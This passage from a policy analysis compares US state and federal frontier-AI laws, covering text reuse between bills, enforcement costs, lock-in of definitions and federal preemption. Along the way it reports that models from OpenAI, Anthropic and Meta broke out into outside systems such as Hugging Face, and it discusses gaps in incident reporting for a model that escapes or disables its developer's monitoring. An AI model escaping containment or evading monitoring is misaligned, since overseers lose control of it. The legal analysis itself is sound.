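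New York's legislature passed the RAISE bill before California's passed SB 53, and some of SB 53's "new" text may have come from it. The count excludes RAISE because it is also a frontier AI bill, so including it could not raise the share of text that comes from laws on present harms.

The only text that California clearly reused from a present-harm law is a 37-word definition. Colorado's 2024 act also has loose equivalents of six other parts of SB 53: the framework, its regular review, both parts of the transparency report, incident reports and protection for trade secrets. Counting those would bring the total for present-harm laws to seven of 25, but they share only an idea with SB 53, so a drafter would still have to write each clause.

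The table also leaves out the parts of SB 53 that put no duty on developers. The longest of these is the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which repeats SB 1047's plan almost word for word, including the 14-member consortium. Counting it would increase SB 1047's share.

### How researchers measure copied text

Researchers who track how laws spread between states often have thousands of bills to compare, so they use software. One common method breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words and counts how many appear in both. For example, SB 53's definition of "model weight" has 22 words, which form 18 five-word sequences. It differs from SB 1047's only in saying "a frontier model" instead of "an artificial intelligence model". Twelve of the 18 sequences also appear in SB 1047, for a score of 67%.

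That score understates the copying, because one small substitution stops every word sequence that contains it from matching. A second method, local alignment, comes from biology, where it is used to compare DNA and protein sequences. It lines up the best-matching passages and allows for gaps and substitutions. For "model weight", it would match 20 of the 22 words, or 91%.

Both methods can miss borrowing when the wording changes. SB 1047 and SB 53 each require a developer to report safety incidents to the state by a deadline, and SB 53's duty was almost certainly adapted from SB 1047's. But the main sentences of the two duties share no five-word sequence, so the first method would score them zero.

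The opposite error is also possible, because two bills can share words but do very different things. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the bill's compute thresholds by regulation to reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". SB 53 repeats that phrase, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The score would be high even though the agency lost its power to change the law. Similarly, the condition that a theft of model weights must cause death or injury takes only seven words, but it excludes most thefts from mandatory reporting.

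Standard legal phrases cause false matches between bills. SB 1047 and SB 53 both end with a clause telling courts to interpret them liberally, as do many unrelated laws. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving less weight to phrases that appear in many bills. Matching on single words is worse. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, lists a Colorado bill on the "Capital Needs of Rural and Frontier Hospitals" as similar to SB 53, presumably because of the word "frontier".

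A similarity score can't show which bill's text was copied from which. AB 2885, SB 942, SB 1047 and SB 53 all contain the same definition of AI, so a program would match any pair of them equally well. Only amendment dates and committee analyses make the order clear. For a single law like SB 53, reading the texts side by side is more reliable than a similarity score, though another reader might classify a few of the 25 items differently.

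### Bargaining over the bill

Borrowing from a present-harm law would save political effort if it settled something people would otherwise fight over. The definition SB 53 borrowed was not in dispute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 kinds of change that lawmakers made to answer opponents' concerns, and none altered the definition.

Reusing SB 1047's text didn't prevent a fight either. The legislature passed that bill in August 2024, and Newsom signed SB 53 thirteen months later, after a veto, an expert report and those 13 concessions. This is not surprising, since the governor had rejected the bill the text came from. SB 1047's author may still have learned from it which clauses the governor and the industry would not accept, but nobody has measured that benefit, and it would come from having an earlier frontier bill.

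### What the state's offices cost

California gave the work of SB 53 to two existing agencies, the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's 2026–27 budget proposals for them, along with requests for related laws.

| Office and law | Positions | Proposed for 2026–27 | Cost per position |
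|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Services: SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 | $309,000 |
| Justice: SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million | $275,000 |
| Justice: AI Transparency Act | 4 | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
| Justice: social media warning labels | 2 | $595,000 | $298,000 |

These are proposed amounts. The committee's staff recommended leaving all four requests open at the hearing in March 2026, so the final amounts may differ.

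SB 53 would therefore cost the two offices about $2.8 million and require ten positions in the first year. That is a tiny fraction of their proposed budgets of $3 billion and $1.3 billion. They already have directors, payroll departments, computer systems and, in the attorney general's case, a whistleblower hotline. Using existing offices saved money, but the savings came from decades of emergency management and consumer protection work rather than from earlier AI laws.

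The Department of Justice has a separate staffing request for each AI law, and its request for SB 53 is twice the size of the one for the AI Transparency Act, which covers AI-generated content. If experience with one law made the next cheaper to enforce, the department might have asked for fewer people for SB 53 or shared some between laws. It had already told the legislature that it could not absorb the work, according to an August 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. It wanted eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries for its Consumer Protection Section, plus outside consultants, at about $2 million a year.

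This is reasonable evidence against a large saving, but it doesn't prove there was none. The AI Transparency Act was new, so the department had little experience with it to reuse. Departments also have a reason to ask for a full team for each new law. A better test will be whether the same people are working on several AI laws a few years from now.

The Office of Emergency Services may get a small benefit of this kind. The same budget proposed two positions and $717,000 for the office's Cybersecurity Integration Center to write a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity. The center also runs SB 53's reporting portal, so its four new employees could help each other. But the guide comes from a cybersecurity law, AB 979, rather than a law on discrimination or deepfakes.

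### A cost the legislature did not see

Giving a new task to an existing office can look free when lawmakers vote on a bill. When the Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated the cost of SB 53 in August 2025, the bill had the attorney general running the incident-reporting system. Amendments in September moved the system to the Office of Emergency Services. The administration later told the Senate's budget staff that the change came too late for the bill's fiscal analysis to include that office's cost. The missing $618,000 is nearly a third of the $2 million a year that the committee had estimated for the Department of Justice.

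After the amendments, the Department of Justice also no longer had to run the incident system, receive audit summaries or write rules on who the law covered. It still asked for eight positions, at a slightly higher annual cost. Enforcement may account for most of the work, or the department may have kept its earlier estimate. Either way, dividing the work between two existing offices seems to have cost more than leaving it with one.

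The Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from consumer-protection cases, would pay for the AI Transparency Act's positions, while general tax revenue would pay for SB 53's. A drafter might want to use the Unfair Competition Law Fund for frontier enforcement as well, but it has little money to spare. After lending $280 million to the state's general budget over two years, it was on course to fall from $216 million to $1.9 million by 2026–27.

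### The cost of a new body

The obvious alternative was a specialist body like SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models. There is no reliable figure for what the board would have cost, partly because its design changed so much that an estimate for the earlier version would not fit the final one. In the earlier version, the board supervised a Frontier Model Division that would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications and charged fees, according to the bill digests on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site. The final version dropped the division and its fees, leaving a nine-member board to approve regulations and guidance written by another agency.

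The closest official figure is for a different proposal, a ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that it would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Even $20 million would be about seven times the amount proposed for SB 53.

Most of that difference probably comes from the commission's powers rather than from its being new. It would have certified companies every year, run audits and investigations, and in some cases delayed increases in an AI system's capabilities. An existing agency with the same powers would also have to hire expensive experts. The cost that clearly comes from starting afresh is smaller. The initiative allowed a loan of up to $10 million to set up the commission if registration fees fell short.

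### What companies pay to comply

The claim that present-harm laws make frontier laws cheaper to comply with has the least evidence. Testing it would require comparing the costs of complying with SB 53 between companies that had already complied with an earlier AI law and companies that had not. No such figures are public, and Colorado's duties never took effect, so companies could not have learned from complying with them.

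Opponents of SB 1047 predicted enormous costs without estimating them. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, concludes that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. It doesn't estimate the cost of compliance or how many companies would do so. Its figure of 111,259 jobs in "one AI-related industry" covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences generally, so many of them presumably have nothing to do with AI. It also gives the rise in capital gains taxes from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%. The study is very weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have cost, though it is good evidence that AI matters to California's economy.

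The available cost estimates for present-harm laws mostly concern government bodies that use AI. StateScoop reported a legislative estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, could cost state and local agencies millions of dollars. Colorado's courts estimated that they would need about $674,000 and 7.6 full-time employees in the first year of the state's 2024 act, mainly for probation services, according to a Colorado General Assembly fiscal note (2024).

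Those costs can be large, but what people learn from that work does not carry over to frontier law. A probation department that gets better at assessing its software will never have to file a frontier framework. Only a few companies, all frontier developers, have to comply with both frontier law and laws like AB 2013 and SB 942. They may be able to use the same lawyers and web pages for both, but most of the work for a frontier framework is testing models and deciding what to do about the results.

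The potential saving is also modest. If complying with SB 53 took ten full-time employees at $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. An earlier law that halved the work would save that company 0.3% of its revenue. The actual saving may be lower, because the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily.

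### When frontier laws copy one another

New York and Illinois reused far more when they copied SB 53. According to Cooley, the amended RAISE Act copies its framework requirements and definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, and its definition of a frontier model is almost verbatim. Cooley's account and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three state laws, together show that New York shares at least 14 of the 25 items in the tally with SB 53. The actual number may be higher, because neither firm compares every definition. It cannot exceed 21, because New York dropped the whistleblower section, which contains three duties and one defined term.

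New York probably saved little drafting work, because its lawmakers had already written a complete law before they replaced most of it. They did, however, settle their dispute with Governor Hochul.

Reuse saved more work for companies. The original RAISE Act had its own safety protocol, a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of California's 50, and a yearly audit. A developer covered by both laws would have had to maintain two sets of documents based on different definitions of risk. Cooley now thinks developers can use a single compliance approach if they account for differences such as New York's shorter reporting deadline and ownership disclosures.

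Illinois benefited more from copying because it began with a text that two states had already accepted. MultiState reports that SB 315 passed overwhelmingly and that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard built from state laws, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". With most of the text settled, supporters could concentrate on independent audits, which California and New York had both dropped. This is the best example of what advocates of reuse promise, that drafters can borrow the routine parts and spend their effort on something new, although Illinois borrowed those parts from other frontier laws.

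Illinois copied from both California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to theirs, and the penalties match New York's. The ownership disclosure also follows New York's, but developers must renew it every year instead of every two. Illinois requires monthly updates for whistleblowers and quarterly reports to directors. Both requirements are already in California's law, SB 53, and date back to the vetoed SB 1047, although the firm presents them as Illinois improvements on California's law.

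Copying did not save New York or Illinois the work of setting up an office. Staff in California's ten proposed positions cannot read incident reports for the other two states, so each state needs its own staff. In this one respect, a state's own older laws are more useful than another state's frontier law, because they may already have created an agency with staff and legal powers.

Copying from one frontier law to another saved much more drafting work than borrowing from present-harm laws, and probably much more compliance work. It probably saved more bargaining too, partly because New York gave up disputed provisions. The state dropped its audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models to match a law that California had already weakened to satisfy its own opponents.

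### What New York and Illinois inherited

When New York copied California's text, it copied the mistakes too, including the gap in incident reporting. It also gave up two provisions that covered more than California's.

The original RAISE Act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. That test would have covered a well-funded start-up with no sales, which California's revenue test misses.

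The original act also covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, meaning they were trained on the stronger model's outputs. Distillation can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities with much less computation. The amended definition covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it excludes distilled models below that level, regardless of their abilities.

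Copying weakened some parts of New York's law but broadened others. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe and removed the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million to train. New York also kept its own shorter reporting deadline. Its lawmakers could also have kept the spending test and the distillation rule without giving up the definitions that let companies use one set of documents in both states.

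## Whether early definitions lock in, and how to keep them changeable

So far, definitions in present-harm AI laws have not locked in. Colorado, the clearest test, replaced most of its 2024 definitions before companies had to comply with them. The risk of lock-in is greater for early frontier definitions, especially the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which legislators keep copying. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let an agency raise that threshold but not lower it, and would stop states from adding many rules of their own.

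### How a legal choice becomes hard to change

Path dependence is the idea that early choices limit later ones. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) argues that each step along a political path can make the next step in the same direction more attractive than the alternatives. He borrows the idea from economics, where a technology can stay dominant because people have learned to use it and built other products around it. Pierson thinks the effect is often stronger in politics, because bad statutes don't face competition the way bad products do, and politicians often deliberately make their laws hard to undo.

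In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Oona Hathaway (2001) applies the idea to courts, which usually have to follow their earlier decisions. She also describes how law may stay stable for long periods and then change quickly in a crisis, and how the order in which options come up may affect which one is chosen.

Compliance costs are one of several mechanisms that could make a definition of AI hard to change. The cost of redoing compliance work is a good reason to keep a rule, unlike money already spent, which companies can't recover whether or not the rule changes. When Colorado changed its law, the law firm Baker Botts advised companies that had prepared for the 2024 act to check whether their compliance programs needed updating.

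Cross-references can also cause problems, because a definition written for one law may not suit another. Colorado's new act takes its definition of "consumer" from the state's privacy law, which excludes employees and job applicants. The drafters therefore had to cite only part of that definition, add employees and applicants, and override some of the privacy law's exceptions in another section.

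Courts may carry an old meaning into a new statute. In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), the US Supreme Court considered whether HIV without symptoms could be a disability under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Congress had taken the act's definition of disability almost word for word from an earlier law, and the Court treated this as a sign that Congress also wanted the earlier interpretation. Similarly, a ruling on whether a simple word filter "infers" anything under California's social media law could affect how courts read the identical definition in SB 53.

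Finally, people may come to depend on a rule. Illinois's audit requirement will bring business to auditing firms, which would lose clients if the state narrowed its definition of a large developer. But some interest groups push for change. In October 2026, while Colorado's attorney general was writing rules under the new act, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for narrower rules, and the privacy group EPIC and two other organizations asked for stronger ones.

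### Telling lock-in from continuity

A definition may stay in force for years simply because it works. Its survival is lock-in only if all of the following are true:

- People who could change the definition know of a better one.
- The old definition survives mainly because changing it has become costly.
- Those costs come from the early choice itself, for example from compliance programs, court rulings or other laws that rely on it.

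This test excludes ordinary political defeats. SB 53's injury requirement for reporting a loss of control is a bad rule, but legislators adopted it in 2025 to satisfy opponents, and no older law had made the better version hard to adopt. The test also excludes neglect, such as the few federal texts that still refer to Congress's older definition of AI, because correcting them would take almost no effort.

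### What survived in Colorado

Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 act, on May 14, 2026, thirteen days after the bill was introduced. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from industry, xAI's lawsuit and a working group that Polis had formed soon after signing the 2024 act.

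The table compares the main terms of the 2024 act with Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Term in the 2024 act | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence system; high-risk system | Removed in favor of "automated decision-making technology" |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Removed |
| Substantial factor | Removed in favor of "materially influence" |
| Consequential decision | Kept, without legal services and with more detail on pay and prices |
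| Deployer | Kept, but applied to the new category of technology |
| Developer | Kept, with the addition of component makers and several new exclusions |
| Intentional and substantial modification | Kept as a term, with a new meaning |
| Trade secret | Kept, with the same cross-reference |

Colorado completely removed the definition of AI in its 2024 act, which is fairly strong evidence against lock-in. That definition was the part of the act that most resembled SB 53. Whether the new law covers a piece of software no longer depends on whether the software counts as AI.

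Colorado changed the wording much more than the framing. Under the 2024 act, a modification counted if it created a new risk of algorithmic discrimination. It now counts if it materially changes the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Further training that made a model able to help with a biological weapon would probably still not count, because no company would advertise or contract for that use. The new act also excludes from its definition of "developer" a company that builds a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to others for consequential decisions. A drafter who started from the new text would therefore have to change even more than one who started from the 2024 act.

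But this framing suits a law about hiring and lending, and nobody was trying to turn Colorado's act into a frontier law, so the framing's survival looks like continuity rather than lock-in. Colorado is also an easy test of whether early definitions can be changed, because the duties had not taken effect, no court had settled what the definitions meant, and many of the affected companies wanted them changed. A definition that companies had followed for ten years would be a harder test.

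The new act may itself be delayed. At the request of xAI and the state, a federal court temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or its replacement. The order protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general's October 2026 draft rules still kept the new act's starting date of January 1, 2027.

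### Attempts to strengthen SB 53

SB 53 is a better test because it is in force, it has a known defect, and powerful people want to fix it. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a request for changes to SB 53 on August 21, 2026. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts by then. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed.

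OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Its definition would limit these incidents to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it would bring in some near misses. But the definition would not cover a model that escapes and contacts nobody, a model that disables its own developer's monitoring, or the theft of the developer's weights.

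Governor Newsom responded with an executive order in September. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047, including the "kill switch". An executive order can tell state agencies to draft rules, but it cannot amend SB 53, which gives those agencies almost no power to make rules for developers.

The order also convened experts to recommend changes and told agencies to speed up work on two laws Newsom had just signed. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organizations that can assess AI models for safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* calls them "effectively super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Agencies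 can carry out both laws without further legislation.

The resulting recommendations, summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), appeared on November 18. They propose that California:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- expand incident reporting and require companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models
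- give the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

None of the four would bind companies without legislation. SB 53 lets developers write their own standards, requires no independent testing, and gives no agency the power to shut down a model or limit how a company develops one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

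If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the compute threshold would no longer decide who has to follow the basic standards. That would be a big change from the frontier laws passed so far. But the phrase comes from a press release, and legislators may well keep a threshold in the bill.

None of this shows lock-in yet. OpenAI made its request only ten days before August 31, the last day for passing most bills in 2026, so waiting until 2027 is normal. The fate of a 2027 bill will be more informative. Lock-in would be a good explanation if legislators rejected a better incident definition because New York, Illinois and the companies' compliance programs all rely on the present one. If the bill failed only because companies did not want to report more incidents, its failure would be another political defeat rather than evidence of lock-in.

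### How federal preemption could freeze a definition

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can make a poor definition last longer because states lose the power to correct it and only Congress can. The most relevant proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

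The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows much of SB 53's text, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its compute threshold. But the federal drafters evidently did not feel bound to keep SB 53's mistakes, and they corrected some of them. Stolen weights and a loss of control count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. A developer counts as large if, together with its affiliates, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. This test would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales, though it would still miss one with no sales.

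The bill handles the definition of AI less well. It refers to the 2020 federal definition, which includes the phrase "human-defined objectives" that California avoided, and also applies it to an "artificial intelligence model". Cross-references also go wrong easily. The bill numbers its definitions (1) to (22), but other clauses place the compute threshold in "subsection (l)", which does not exist. The drafters evidently meant the twelfth definition, since l is the twelfth letter, and a court would probably work this out.

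The threshold is the part of the definition most likely to freeze. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them. Suppose that by 2029 better training methods allow a developer to match a dangerous 2026 model with 2×10^25 operations. The new model would fall outside the federal law, and the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover it.

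States might not be able to fill the gap. Section 9 would stop them from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting. For incident reporting, the ban covers any "AI model", although the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. As a result, no AI-specific law could require the developer of the 2029 model to report a safety incident.

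The gap is less certain for transparency and auditing. The ban in those areas depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. A state could argue that the dangers of a smaller model fall outside the ban. The meaning of "new" is also unclear, since California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a court would not have to follow a sponsor's summary.

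Section 9 would probably block two of California's November proposals, independent testing and wider incident reporting. It does not mention emergency shutdowns or limits on recursive self-improvement, so California could argue that the state can still adopt those. But a court might find that a state shutdown power conflicts with the bill's system of federal emergency orders.

Most laws on present harms would survive. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI. California could therefore keep suing AI companies under its Unfair Competition Law, even if it lost SB 53.

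The ban in section 9 has no expiry date. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two lead sponsors, which would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. That ban was broader, but it would have lapsed unless Congress renewed it.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The patchwork argument is good in general but weaker for frontier law, because the three state laws already share most of their definitions. The bill is more flexible about what companies must do than about which companies it covers. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for companies'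 safety frameworks and review them every year.

### Ways to keep a definition changeable

The simplest remedy is to write separate definitions for separate purposes, so legislators can change one law without affecting another. SB 53 does this by copying AB 2885's definition of AI instead of referring to it. But legislators then have to correct any mistake in every copy. A sensible compromise is to share the definition of AI, which makes very little difference in a frontier law, and to write new definitions of the covered models, companies and incidents. Drafters can also instruct courts not to assume that the interpretation of an earlier law applies to the new one.

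Another remedy is to let an agency update the definition. Colorado's attorney general may write rules that clarify "materially influence" with presumptions and examples, but may not replace the statutory definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation. The European Commission can already change the EU's compute threshold this way.

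A power to update definitions is useful only if the agency has the staff to use it. Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for its first year of work on SB 26-189, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time position. That may be enough to write some rules about consumer notices, but it would not be enough to follow changes in how companies train frontier models.

A required review is easier to get through a legislature, because the legislature keeps the final decision. According to the California Legislature, the final version of SB 53 requires only that the Department of Technology advise each year, starting in 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The list omits "critical safety incident", the definition that failed in July 2026. A better clause would cover every definition that triggers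 a duty, require an extra review after a serious incident, and guarantee a legislative hearing on the recommendations.

Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a law, but the effect depends on what happens if they do nothing. In April 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that AB 2885 put the definition of AI in a section due to expire in 2029, and suggested moving the definition or changing the date. The wording was still in force in 2026, when the committee's analysis of SB 813 quoted it as existing law. By then, SB 942 and SB 53 also had their own copies in the Business and Professions Code. If the original section expires, those copies will remain, but laws that only cite that section, such as the one on social media reports, will refer to a definition that no longer exists.

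Colorado's new act makes better use of an expiry date. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, the company normally gets 60 days to do so before the state sues. This right to correct violations ends on January 1, 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many companies were given the 60 days and how many failed to correct the violation in time. Legislators will have two years of reports before they decide whether to extend the right, and if they do nothing, enforcement becomes stricter.

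Expiry dates work well for concessions like this one and for federal preemption, but they are much riskier for a frontier law's main duties. Opponents could end incident reporting, for example, by blocking one renewal vote.

### The case against easy updating

Developers have trouble planning around a definition that is easy to change. A frontier developer decides on the size of a training run well before it starts, and a new threshold could bring the company under the law halfway through the run. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring at least 180 days before a final regulation takes effect and applying the regulation only to later obligations. A frontier law that allowed its thresholds to be lowered could do the same.

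Colorado has no such delay. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect in January 2027. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this statement would not bind the office later. The complaint is reasonable regardless of the rules' merits.

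Agencies may also use their powers too broadly. The Chamber argued that several draft rules went beyond the statute, and wanted a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. The act expressly allows presumptions, but a broad one can have much the same effect as a broader definition, without a vote by the legislature.

An updating power can just as easily weaken a law. An official who opposed regulation could raise a compute threshold until the law covered no existing model. The FRONTIER Act lists factors the Under Secretary must consider but sets no maximum threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was as easy to rescind as to issue, while SB 53 has kept the same threshold because changing it would take a new law.

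In the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues say that making rules too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. For that to work, someone must have the power to act on the evidence, but that power must be limited.

A frontier law could let an agency adjust the compute threshold within fixed limits, for example between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, after public comment and with 180 days' notice. The agency could then respond to more efficient training without being able to exempt every company or regulate every chatbot. The legislature should continue to decide which kinds of harm the law covers and whether the state may shut down a model, because those decisions involve value judgments that measuring changes in training cannot settle.
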